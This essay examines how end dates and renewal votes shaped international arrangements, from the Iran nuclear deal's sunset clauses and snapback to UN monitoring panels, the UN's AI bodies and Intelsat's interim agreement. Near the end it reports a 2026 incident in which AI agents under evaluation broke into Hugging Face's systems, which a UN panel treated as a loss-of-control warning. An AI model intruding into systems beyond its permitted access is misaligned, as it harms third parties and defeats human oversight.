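### Which limits ended when

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which includes its text as an attachment. *Annex I*, as published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, sets out how long most of the limits last. These periods run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 (UN Security Council, 2018). The UN's own restrictions run from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015.

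| Limit or duty | Duration | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on trade in major conventional arms with Iran | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile technology | 8 years | October 2023 |
| Bar on building up a stock of advanced centrifuges | 8 years | January 2024 |
| Resolution 2231, including the power to restore UN sanctions | 10 years | 18 October 2025 |
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the basic IR-1 type | 10 years | January 2026 |
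| Enrichment to at most 3.67 per cent, a stockpile of at most 300 kg, and no enrichment at the underground Fordow site | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Daily access for inspectors at the Natanz enrichment site, and deadlines for settling disputes over access elsewhere | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
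| Ban on listed weapons work, such as computer models of nuclear explosions | No end date | None |
| Early notice to the IAEA of new nuclear facilities | As long as Iran's inspection agreement lasts | None |

Iran also promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and remained bound by the NPT and its ordinary inspections. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and to seek its ratification within eight years. Ratification would have made that access lasting, but Iran did not commit to ratifying the protocol.

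The order of the dates was sensible. Inspectors would have gone on tracking centrifuge parts for five years after the enrichment limits ended, and uranium ore for ten, a kind of run-off provision that New START lacked. The staggered dates also meant that the limits would not all lapse at once, as the main naval limits did on 31 December 1936.

One gap in the schedule is harder to defend. The power to restore UN sanctions was due to end in October 2025, but the limits on enrichment level and stockpile were due to last until January 2031. Between those dates, other states would have needed a new Security Council resolution to punish a breach, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

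Some of the UN restrictions could also end early if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. But no finding could postpone the scheduled end dates, which applied even if the IAEA never reached that conclusion.

### From two months to a year, and back

Negotiators judged the limits largely by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer. The Obama administration estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the deal and would be at least a year under it. In an April 2015 radio interview, Obama said that by years 13 to 15 breakout time could have shrunk "almost down to zero".

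A rough calculation reproduces the first two figures. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. If an IR-1 does about 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550. The permitted 300 kg stockpile already represents about 900 units, which leaves 4,500, or about a year's work for the centrifuges.

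Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had 10,000 kg of enriched uranium. Starting with that much partly enriched uranium left only about 1,450 units of enrichment work, which those centrifuges could do in two months.

The stockpile limit therefore mattered even more than the centrifuge limit. Iran would have needed about six months with 10,000 centrifuges and only 300 kg, but about four months with 5,060 centrifuges and an ample stockpile. It helped that the stockpile limit lasted five years longer than the centrifuge limit.

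The deal's terms also allowed breakout time to fall later. From the end of year eight, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 advanced centrifuges a year, though without their rotors until year ten. At that rate it would have had 2,800 by the end of year 15. If each did five times the work of an IR-1, breakout would have taken about six weeks once Iran had rebuilt its stockpile, and Iran could then have added as many machines as it liked.

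### Whether Iran only had to wait

Critics argued that Iran could get everything it wanted by obeying the deal. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made this objection to the US Congress in March 2015, before the talks had finished. On this view, Iran would get sanctions relief at the start, keep its engineers employed, and end up with a legal industrial enrichment programme. The deal's preface describes much the same path, from initial limits through "gradual evolution" to a commercial programme, but adds that the programme must be exclusively peaceful. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that centrifuges built from year eight would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial period ended.

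This is the preparation time problem again, except that the deal authorised the preparation, which at least let inspectors see it. Iran had to store the new machines at Natanz under continuous monitoring, whereas the Japanese navy could design the *Yamato* in secret.

Defenders replied that Iran would not have signed a permanent deal. Under the interim agreement of November 2013, the final deal was already meant to last for a limited period, after which Iran would be treated like any other non-nuclear member of the NPT. So the other powers had conceded early that the deal would be temporary. That doesn't prove Iran would have refused every permanent limit, though it's hard to see why it would have reopened a point it had won.

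Defenders of the deal also pointed to its permanent duties, but these were weaker than they looked. Inspectors can count centrifuges in a hall much more easily than they can find a computer model of a nuclear explosion, so the ban on such models would have relied mostly on intelligence agencies.

The best argument for the deal was that delay was valuable. Iran's government might change, or lose interest in a bomb. Obama argued in August 2015 that even if neither happened, the United States would still have all its current options in 15 years, including force, and would know much more about the programme. Critics answered that Iran would by then be richer, have better centrifuges and be harder to sanction again.

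Critics judged the deal against a permanent ban, so they saw a breakout time near zero in 2031 as a terrible result, while defenders judged it against no deal and saw a return to roughly the danger of 2015 after a decade or more of safety. The defenders had the stronger argument because no permanent ban was on offer in 2015, but they had no plan for 2031 beyond hoping that something would have improved by then.

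### Why the prediction was never tested

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018, less than two and a half years after Implementation Day and more than five years before the first limit on Iran's centrifuges was due to loosen. Before the US withdrawal, the IAEA had found Iran within the main limits. This does not support either side, because the critics also expected Iran to comply while it waited for the limits to end.

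Iran stopped implementing its commitments in stages from May 2019, citing the return of American sanctions. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put breakout time at one or two weeks. By September 2025 Iran held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to the *E3 joint statement on Iran* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025), issued by Britain, France and Germany. The danger that critics had forecast for about 2030 arrived years early, and it did not depend on any nuclear limit expiring.

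The end dates may still have contributed to the US withdrawal. When Trump announced it, he called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable", and he also complained about missiles, inspections and Iran's conduct in the region. Whereas the coffee quotas had expired for every member, only Iran's limits expired under the JCPOA. That helped persuade Iran to join but gave the next American president a reason to withdraw.

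### A veto that restores sanctions

Normally, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block sanctions with a veto. The drafters of Resolution 2231 reversed this, so that a veto would bring the old sanctions back. Diplomats call the procedure snapback. It worked as follows:

1. A party with a complaint first took it through the deal's own dispute procedure, which lasted up to 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it.
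2. If that failed, any participating state could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. If the Council did not adopt it, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force automatically.

As the law professor Galbraith (2021) points out, this effectively let any one of seven states end key parts of the resolution on 30 days' notice. Britain, for example, could complain and then veto the new resolution needed to keep the sanctions off. Russia could not use its own veto to protect Iran, because the sanctions would return without a vote.

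The resolution named the United States as a participant in the deal, which led to a dispute after it left. In August 2020, two months before the UN arms restrictions were due to expire, the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback. It argued in a letter to the United Nations (2020) that leaving the deal had not affected its rights under the resolution. Most of the Council rejected the argument, and the restrictions lapsed in October. This was the first attempt to use snapback because an end date was approaching, and the second attempt succeeded.

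### The deadline of 18 October 2025

Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the matter to the Security Council for more than five years, while Iran's stockpile grew. They spent much of that time trying to bring both Iran and the United States back into the deal. If the three countries did nothing by 18 October 2025, the resolution would end and they would permanently lose the power to restore the old sanctions. Restoring the sanctions took 30 days, so they had to decide by mid-September.

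The E3 had other reasons to act in 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran then shut out the inspectors. The E3 no longer knew where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025), the amount was more than nine times what the IAEA considers roughly enough for one bomb.

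Still, an offer they made in July shows how much the date mattered. They would agree to a limited, one-time extension of the resolution and its snapback power if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with the highly enriched uranium. The extension would have let them delay snapback without losing the power to trigger it. In August they told the UN, in a letter quoted by The National (2025), that they would trigger snapback unless Iran accepted a diplomatic solution or the extension by the end of the month.

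Iran didn't meet the conditions. On 28 August, 51 days before the power expired, the three governments notified the Security Council. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the notification was unlawful because it violated the deal's dispute procedure.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed snapback to 18 April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). That draft urged the parties to resume negotiations but did not make the delay depend on the E3's conditions. The old sanctions returned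 at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

An expiring power to punish, unlike an expiring limit, gives states a reason to act before it expires, even if keeping the threat would be worth more than imposing the penalty. If the power had been permanent, the E3 could have kept offering Iran more time. But five years of the threat had not stopped Iran's programme, and without a deadline the E3 might have waited another five.

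The E3 could either restore all the sanctions or let them lapse permanently. They chose to restore them, which brought back six resolutions and cancelled the October end date. The restored sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them requires a new resolution that Britain, France or the United States can veto.

### What has followed

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back, arguing that all UN measures against Iran ended under the deal. The drafters had ensured that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but enforcement still depends on ordinary Council decisions, which Russia and China can obstruct. The restored resolutions provide for a panel of experts to report violations. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council went a year without a panel because it could not agree on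 whom to appoint. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reports that by October the United States was seeking a new monitoring body.

Snapback did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites either. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. A memorandum in mid-June ended more than three months of fighting and opened 60 days of talks, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). The draft terms required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and offered to waive American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

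In November Iran was still refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Under the deal's original schedule, inspectors would have had daily access to Natanz until January 2031.

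## United Nations mandates renewed by vote, from sanctions monitors to the AI panel

Russia ended two UN monitoring bodies, one that investigated chemical attacks in Syria and one that tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea. Both had short mandates that lapsed unless the Security Council renewed them, and any permanent member could veto a renewal. In September 2026, Russia also vetoed the experts who were to monitor the restored sanctions on Iran.

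The UN General Assembly also gives some of its bodies end dates, but none of its 193 members has a veto. The Assembly decides by a majority of those voting, or by a two-thirds majority on important questions. The UN's two AI bodies belong to the Assembly.

### The investigators of chemical attacks in Syria

The Security Council unanimously set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015, after Russia and the United States proposed it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, already had a mission that could establish whether a chemical attack had taken place. The Mechanism, a joint body of the OPCW and the UN, had to find out who was responsible. According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015.

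The Council renewed the mandate in 2016, but so late that many experienced staff had left. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Uruguay's delegate puts the resulting interruption at six months, which is more than a fifth of the time the Mechanism existed.

The next renewal was due by 17 November 2017. The investigators were to report on 26 October on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days earlier, the United States called a vote on a one-year extension. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked the Council to postpone the vote until 7 November so that members could discuss the report. The Council rejected the delay by eight votes to four, and Russia vetoed the extension.

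Both sides had a point about the timing. A renewal vote is meant to let members judge a body's work, and Russia wanted to see the report before voting. Britain's ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, objected that linking the mandate to the report would politicise it. Investigators who know that their jobs depend on a vote held just after they name a culprit have a reason not to name one whom a permanent member wants to protect.

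The report blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2016, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The Council then voted three more times.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | One year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
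| 16 November 2017 | One year, with some changes to methods (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | One year, with new instructions (Russia and China, put forward by Bolivia) | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November 2017 | 30 days (Japan) | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the sites of the attacks and could not fully account for who had handled the evidence. The investigators had explained that they could not visit because of the danger and the time that had passed. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017) records that Egypt's delegate also called for site visits and Ethiopia's mentioned doubts about the conclusions.

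The approaching end date gave Russia some leverage. The second American draft encouraged the investigators to tell the Council when they could not reach a site. Japan's draft asked the Secretary-General for proposals on how the Mechanism should work, in language that the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, called "virtually identical" to Russia's. According to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), Nebenzia replied that no extension was possible without fixing the Mechanism's "fundamental shortcomings". Russia would have lost very little by accepting an extra 30 days if it had mainly wanted reform, but the mandate ended at midnight.

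For the next seven months, no international body had the job of assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria. OPCW inspectors confirmed attacks but could not name the attackers, which their director-general called a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. In April 2018, days after an alleged attack in Douma, the Security Council failed to adopt either of two rival plans for a new investigation (UN News' *Security Council fails to adopt three resolutions on chemical weapons use*).

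Britain and 30 other countries then proposed giving the task to the OPCW's own staff. The proposal went to the conference of all OPCW members, where no country has a veto and two thirds of those voting are enough. It passed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI. The new mandate covered the cases on which the Mechanism had not reported, and it had no end date. In April 2020 the OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, when the Mechanism was still operating.

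### The panel on North Korea

The Panel of Experts on North Korea lasted much longer. From 2009 it investigated how North Korea evaded UN sanctions, first imposed in 2006. The Council renewed it unanimously every year, most recently in March 2023, when it extended the mandate to 30 April 2024 (United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Expert Panel Overseeing Sanctions* (2023)).

Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations over the next renewal. The United States wrote five drafts in less than four weeks. China wanted the Council's sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before they went to the Council. Because the committee works by consensus, this would have let any Council member block a report. Russia wanted a sunset clause for the sanctions themselves, so that the Council would have to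 renew them every year.

The United States did not accept the sunset clause, but it made some concessions. It agreed to make the panel's midterm report confidential and to let the committee report to the Council less often, and it added that the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by 30 April 2025.

Russia vetoed the extension on 28 March 2024, with 13 members voting in favour and China abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* gives both sides' reasons. Russia's delegate called the panel "a weapon" and said it printed biased information and analysed newspaper headlines. The American delegate replied that in the past year the panel had started to report on Russia's own violations. Several members accused Russia of buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, and South Korea's delegate compared the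 veto to destroying a security camera to avoid getting caught. NK News reported that talks to save the panel failed and that it disbanded at the end of April.

The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date. The panel needed a new resolution to continue, while the sanctions would have needed one to end, and any permanent member could block either. If the other members had accepted Russia's sunset clause, Russia could have ended all the sanctions a year later with a single veto. (The Iran resolution avoided this problem by making a veto restore sanctions.)

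Refusing the clause was probably the right choice, even though it meant losing the panel. A group of governments can set up a new monitor without Russia, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Still, Russia and China had a reasonable complaint about how long the sanctions last. China's delegate said that sanctions should not "be indefinite", and the United States alone could currently keep them in place even if the other 14 members thought they had failed.

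The panel's record also shows why past renewals may be a poor guide to the next one. The chance of renewal seems to have dropped sharply once the panel reported on a permanent member that was growing closer to North Korea. If a monitor needs the consent of states it may have to investigate, doing its job can raise *n*, the expiry model's term for the chance that someone blocks the renewal of a good body.

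### What an outside monitor can do

In October 2024, eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, or MSMT (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint statement on establishing Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, 2024). The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France. The team works outside the UN, so Russia and China cannot veto its mandate.

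38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the gains and losses from this change. Russia and China can no longer use their positions in the UN system to keep violations by their own companies and citizens out of public reports. But their challenges to the panel's evidence from within had also given more weight to the findings that withstood them. 38 North expected neutral governments to be less willing to answer questions from a group outside the UN, and warned that the group's members might be lenient with China to protect their trade with it.

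The team does report on China and Russia. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, most of them in China, and that they earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It also reports that North Koreans are making military drones in Russian factories. The team informed 35 countries of its findings before publication and included replies that contained new information.

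The upper estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lower one, so the monitoring is not precise. It has still had some practical effect. In October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union cited the team's findings in a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

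Enforcement may nonetheless have weakened. A Seoul-based human rights group reported in June that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded without UN oversight, with shipments going through China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The loss of the panel is only one possible cause. The panel could publicise violations but not stop ships, and China and Russia might have let the trade grow even if it had continued.

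### The Internet Governance Forum

The General Assembly has had much less trouble renewing the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss how the internet should work. The Forum has no oversight powers, and its discussions are not binding. A UN summit in Tunis created it in 2005 and asked the Secretary-General to examine within five years whether it should continue.

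The first renewal was the most contested. China argued in 2009 that the Forum should not get another five years without reform, because it had done nothing about American control of the internet's central address system. In December 2010 the Assembly extended the mandate for five years anyway. A UN working group on improving the Forum recommended in its 2012 report more concrete results from the meetings, steadier funding and more participation from developing countries.

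The UN General Assembly gave the Internet Governance Forum ten more years in December 2015 and again asked for better working methods and wider participation. In December 2025, at a review twenty years after the Tunis summit, it made the Forum permanent. By then, few supported closing it. The Forum depends on voluntary donations, and the possibility that its mandate would end had made it harder to raise money and plan ahead. The Assembly also called for more stable funding.

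The end dates therefore gave critics two chances to ask for changes, and the critics got modest ones. The Forum may have been renewed easily as much because it is weak as because of the Assembly's voting rule. A government that dislikes the Forum can ignore it, so it has little reason to try to close it. In the expiry model, *Lb* (the harm from keeping a bad body) and *Lg* (the harm from losing a good one) are both small for the Forum. They would be far larger for an AI authority that could shut down a training run.

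### The working groups on cyber security

Expiry had a much greater effect on the UN's talks on cyber security. From 2004 the General Assembly set up six expert groups to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. Each group had a fixed term, and the Assembly had to pass a resolution to create the next. The groups worked by consensus, and four of the six agreed on a substantive report. In its 2013 report, the group accepted that international law applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 the next group's report added eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

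The first group had experts from only 15 countries, and later ones had 20 and then 25, which still left out most governments. After the fifth group failed to agree in 2017, Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member. The Assembly approved it in December 2018 by 119 votes to 46, and also approved an American proposal for one more expert group. The two groups worked in parallel on much the same subject until 2021.

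Because each group had an end date, states that wanted a different kind of forum needed only a majority for a new design and did not have to abolish the old one. Expiry worked here roughly as Jefferson had hoped, and it opened the talks to all UN member states.

It also kept governments arguing about what should come next. On 31 December 2020, before the first open group had finished, the Assembly voted 92 to 50 for a Russian proposal to start another in 2021 and run it until 2025. Many opponents objected to choosing a successor before seeing the first group's results. France, Egypt and other states were already promoting a different, permanent forum. Small delegations had particular reason to want a single forum because they had struggled to follow two sets of meetings.

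In July 2025 the members of the second open group agreed by consensus to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, from 2026. This spared them another dispute over the format and a gap in the talks. They still scheduled a review conference every five years. The Mechanism also decides by consensus, so one state can block a recommendation or a reform, but it can't end the Mechanism by refusing to renew it.

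Both bodies became permanent only after a long trial, as the NPT had. The cyber groups changed far more than the Forum during that time, probably because governments disagreed more about who should take part. Unlike the investigators that Russia vetoed, neither body inspects anyone or assigns blame, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from the absence of a veto.

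### How long the UN's AI bodies last

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 without a vote, according to its record. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military AI.

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add briefs on particular subjects. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss international cooperation and the panel presents its report. The meeting's co-chairs write a summary. Neither body can set limits on AI, license a project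 or inspect a data centre.

One of the resolution's two time provisions sets three-year terms for panel members. The current terms run from February 2026 to February 2029 (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The expiry of these terms does not end the panel's mandate.

Under the other provision, the bodies' continuation "may be considered and decided upon" by the Assembly when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at its eighty-second session. That session opens in September 2027, when the panel will have been at work for only about a year and a half.

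The wording is closer to a scheduled review than to a sunset clause. It does not require the Assembly to decide anything, and it sets no end date for either body. The resolution does not state what happens if the Assembly does nothing. The natural reading is that both bodies continue, but a government that wanted to close them could argue that a decision on "continuation" implies that they cannot continue without one.

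The drafters could have prevented that argument with one sentence saying either that the Panel and the Dialogue continue unless the General Assembly decides otherwise, or that they end unless it decides otherwise. A majority could keep the bodies under either rule, but under the first they would also survive if the review ran out of time or ended in deadlock.

The members' terms give the panel a more definite deadline. If the Assembly has not appointed a new group by February 2029, the panel could still exist legally but have no members. The resolution sets out how to choose the first 40, from an open call and a list recommended by the Secretary-General, but does not mention reappointment or later rounds. Opponents could therefore try to stop the panel's work by blocking appointments, without changing its mandate, much as disagreement over whom to appoint kept the Iran sanctions panel from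 starting.

The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's current members by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. In the Security Council, the American vote would have blocked the appointments. The Assembly could presumably continue the panel by appointing a new group the same way, unless many more governments came to oppose it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue was due to open in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On 21 September it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that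 stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans can keep more capable agents under control.

This brief examines a particular event at a named company, which brings the panel a little closer to the work that made enemies for the monitors in Syria and North Korea. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies must balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, and that they lose authority if they fail. Governments will have the panel's early findings at the 2027 review, so they could judge the work or punish the panel for it, the issue Russia and Britain disagreed about in 2017.

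Majority renewal would be harder to combine with real power over AI. The General Assembly can renew its own bodies without a veto, but its resolutions generally cannot bind states outside the UN's internal business. The Security Council can bind states, but a permanent member could veto both the limits on AI and the renewal. An AI authority with its own treaty could use a different voting rule, as the OPCW does. OPCW members decided by a two-thirds majority to take over the investigations that Russia had ended by veto in the Council, though the treaty could not make Syria cooperate.

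## Intelsat: an interim agreement that had to be renegotiated

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under an interim agreement. The agreement required its members to negotiate a lasting one and stayed in force until they did. Intelsat was therefore not in danger of shutting down like the monitors of Syria and North Korea, which ended because the Security Council could not agree to continue them. The United States gave up its majority of the votes in the renegotiation. Forethought, the research group that wants any early world government to be interim, uses Intelsat as its model for an international AI project.

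### A majority for the United States

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the project to April 1961. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race. The US trailed the Soviet Union in rockets but led in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global system with other countries. COMSAT (1978) says it started in February 1963.

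The US was also in a hurry because the telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite network, which would mainly have served rich countries, and because new transatlantic cables might have taken the traffic before any satellite could carry it. The US therefore kept the talks to a small group (Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia) and left out the United Nations and the developing countries. The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964 and entered into force the same day.

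Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the US 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought puts the US share at 60.1 per cent, probably by swapping two digits, since the shares in the annex add up to 100 only if the US has 61.) Members that joined later could have no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The US share could therefore never fall below about 50.6 per cent, which is 83 per cent of 61.

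COMSAT cast the American vote and managed the system. On ordinary questions it could outvote all the other members combined. On fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at first the US also needed some European votes. If 60 days passed without a decision on certain urgent matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply, so the Europeans could delay the first satellites but not stop them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

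### What happened if the talks ran late

Article IX set a timetable for replacing these terms. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969, and the US had to call a conference within three months of the report. The parties then had to "seek to ensure" that the definitive arrangements entered into force by 1 January 1970. This only required them to try. If they missed the date, Article XV would keep the interim agreement in effect "until the entry into force of the definitive arrangements".

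If the talks had collapsed, the US would have kept its majority indefinitely. On paper the default gave it every reason to stall.

The other members had two protections. They could leave on three months' notice, though they would have to pay their share of contracts already signed. The interim agreement also set minimum terms for the definitive arrangements, which had to stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect Intelsat members' investments, and give every party "an opportunity of contributing" to general policy, a phrase that could have meant almost anything. Intelsat's smaller members thus had promises in a binding text five years before the bargaining began, whereas the non-nuclear states in 1995 got political promises in exchange for making the NPT permanent.

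### The renegotiation

The US submitted its position paper in October 1967, after struggling with the question of regional satellite systems, according to an official's memorandum in the National Archives. The conference opened in Washington sixteen months later, on 24 February 1969. The 1964 annex had listed 19 countries. By the time of the conference, Intelsat had 68 member countries, and 63 of them attended, according to COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969).

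With that many members, one might refuse to sign and so keep the old terms in force. The day before the opening, English (1969) circulated a draft American paper on this problem in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*. It concluded that the definitive arrangements could take effect without every earlier member, as long as those who stayed out got a fair financial settlement. The members evidently took a similar view, because the new agreements entered into force after two thirds of them had signed.

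The first conference ended in March without a text and handed the rival proposals to a committee. A second conference met for a month in early 1970, where Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and a working group turned it into a draft over the rest of that year. The final conference opened in April 1971 and agreed the text in May. The agreements took effect in February 1973, a little over three years after the target date. If the interim agreement had expired on the target date, Intelsat would have had satellites in orbit carrying calls for those three years without a legal basis. New START had no clause like Article XV, and its limits ended when the treaty expired.

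The definitive agreements capped the US vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. Management passed from COMSAT to the organisation itself in a transition that lasted until 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) created an Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote and decisions on matters of substance required two thirds of those voting.

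The members also argued over separate regional systems, which the US had wanted to keep out and European governments wanted to allow. They agreed that the Assembly would give its view of any such system. A letter in the U.S. State Department records shows a gap in the draft, which did not make clear whether a favourable recommendation that failed to win two thirds automatically counted as an unfavourable one. One side held that it did. The American writer wanted the ambiguity removed, because the US had already told the European Space Conference what it would do after an unfavourable finding. The founding resolution of the UN's AI panel has the same kind of gap.

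### Why the United States gave up its majority

To get a quick agreement on good terms, the US had promised to renegotiate it later. According to Forethought, American negotiators knew from the start that they would have to make this promise to get control in the early years, and they tried to make that period last as long as possible.

The trade made sense because the decisions the US cared about most came first. The US wanted geostationary satellites rather than the lower ones AT&T was developing, and it got them. Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and can serve poor countries with simpler ground stations. The system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and the renegotiation began that year. Once the system was global, a majority of the votes mattered much less to Washington.

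Everyone also expected the American technical lead to shrink. In the early 1960s, European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they could not. They accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected a stronger one later.

The US could not run a global telephone system by itself. Other countries had to build ground stations or let somebody else build them. They also had to agree to reserve radio frequencies, which was decided in international bodies where each country had one vote. Much of the system's purpose was to win over developing countries in the Cold War, which would have been difficult if the US broke a promise to them.

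The duty to negotiate probably mattered less than these incentives. It gave the talks a starting date, an agenda and a host, so no government had to use its own influence to reopen the terms. But Article XV let the US keep its majority for as long as it could drag out the talks. The US settled because it valued the other members' participation more than its majority, which was not vital to its security because its armed forces had their own satellites.

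Intelsat is also only one case, and Forethought picked it because it worked. The SALT I interim agreement was similarly expected to lead to a fuller treaty, which the US Senate never ratified.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought published a set of notes on how governments might build AGI together. One of them, *AGI and World Government* by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues for interim terms because people will be able to choose better later. Another, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes a draft treaty by MacAskill.

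The draft has nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of chips. Other states, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. The organisation can change this number as the technology advances, unlike Christoph's petaflop-day marker, which is fixed.

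The two-sentence duration clause calls the treaty "the basis of an interim arrangement" and requires members to settle the definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is earlier. If AGI arrived in 2030, the definitive arrangements would be due by 2035.

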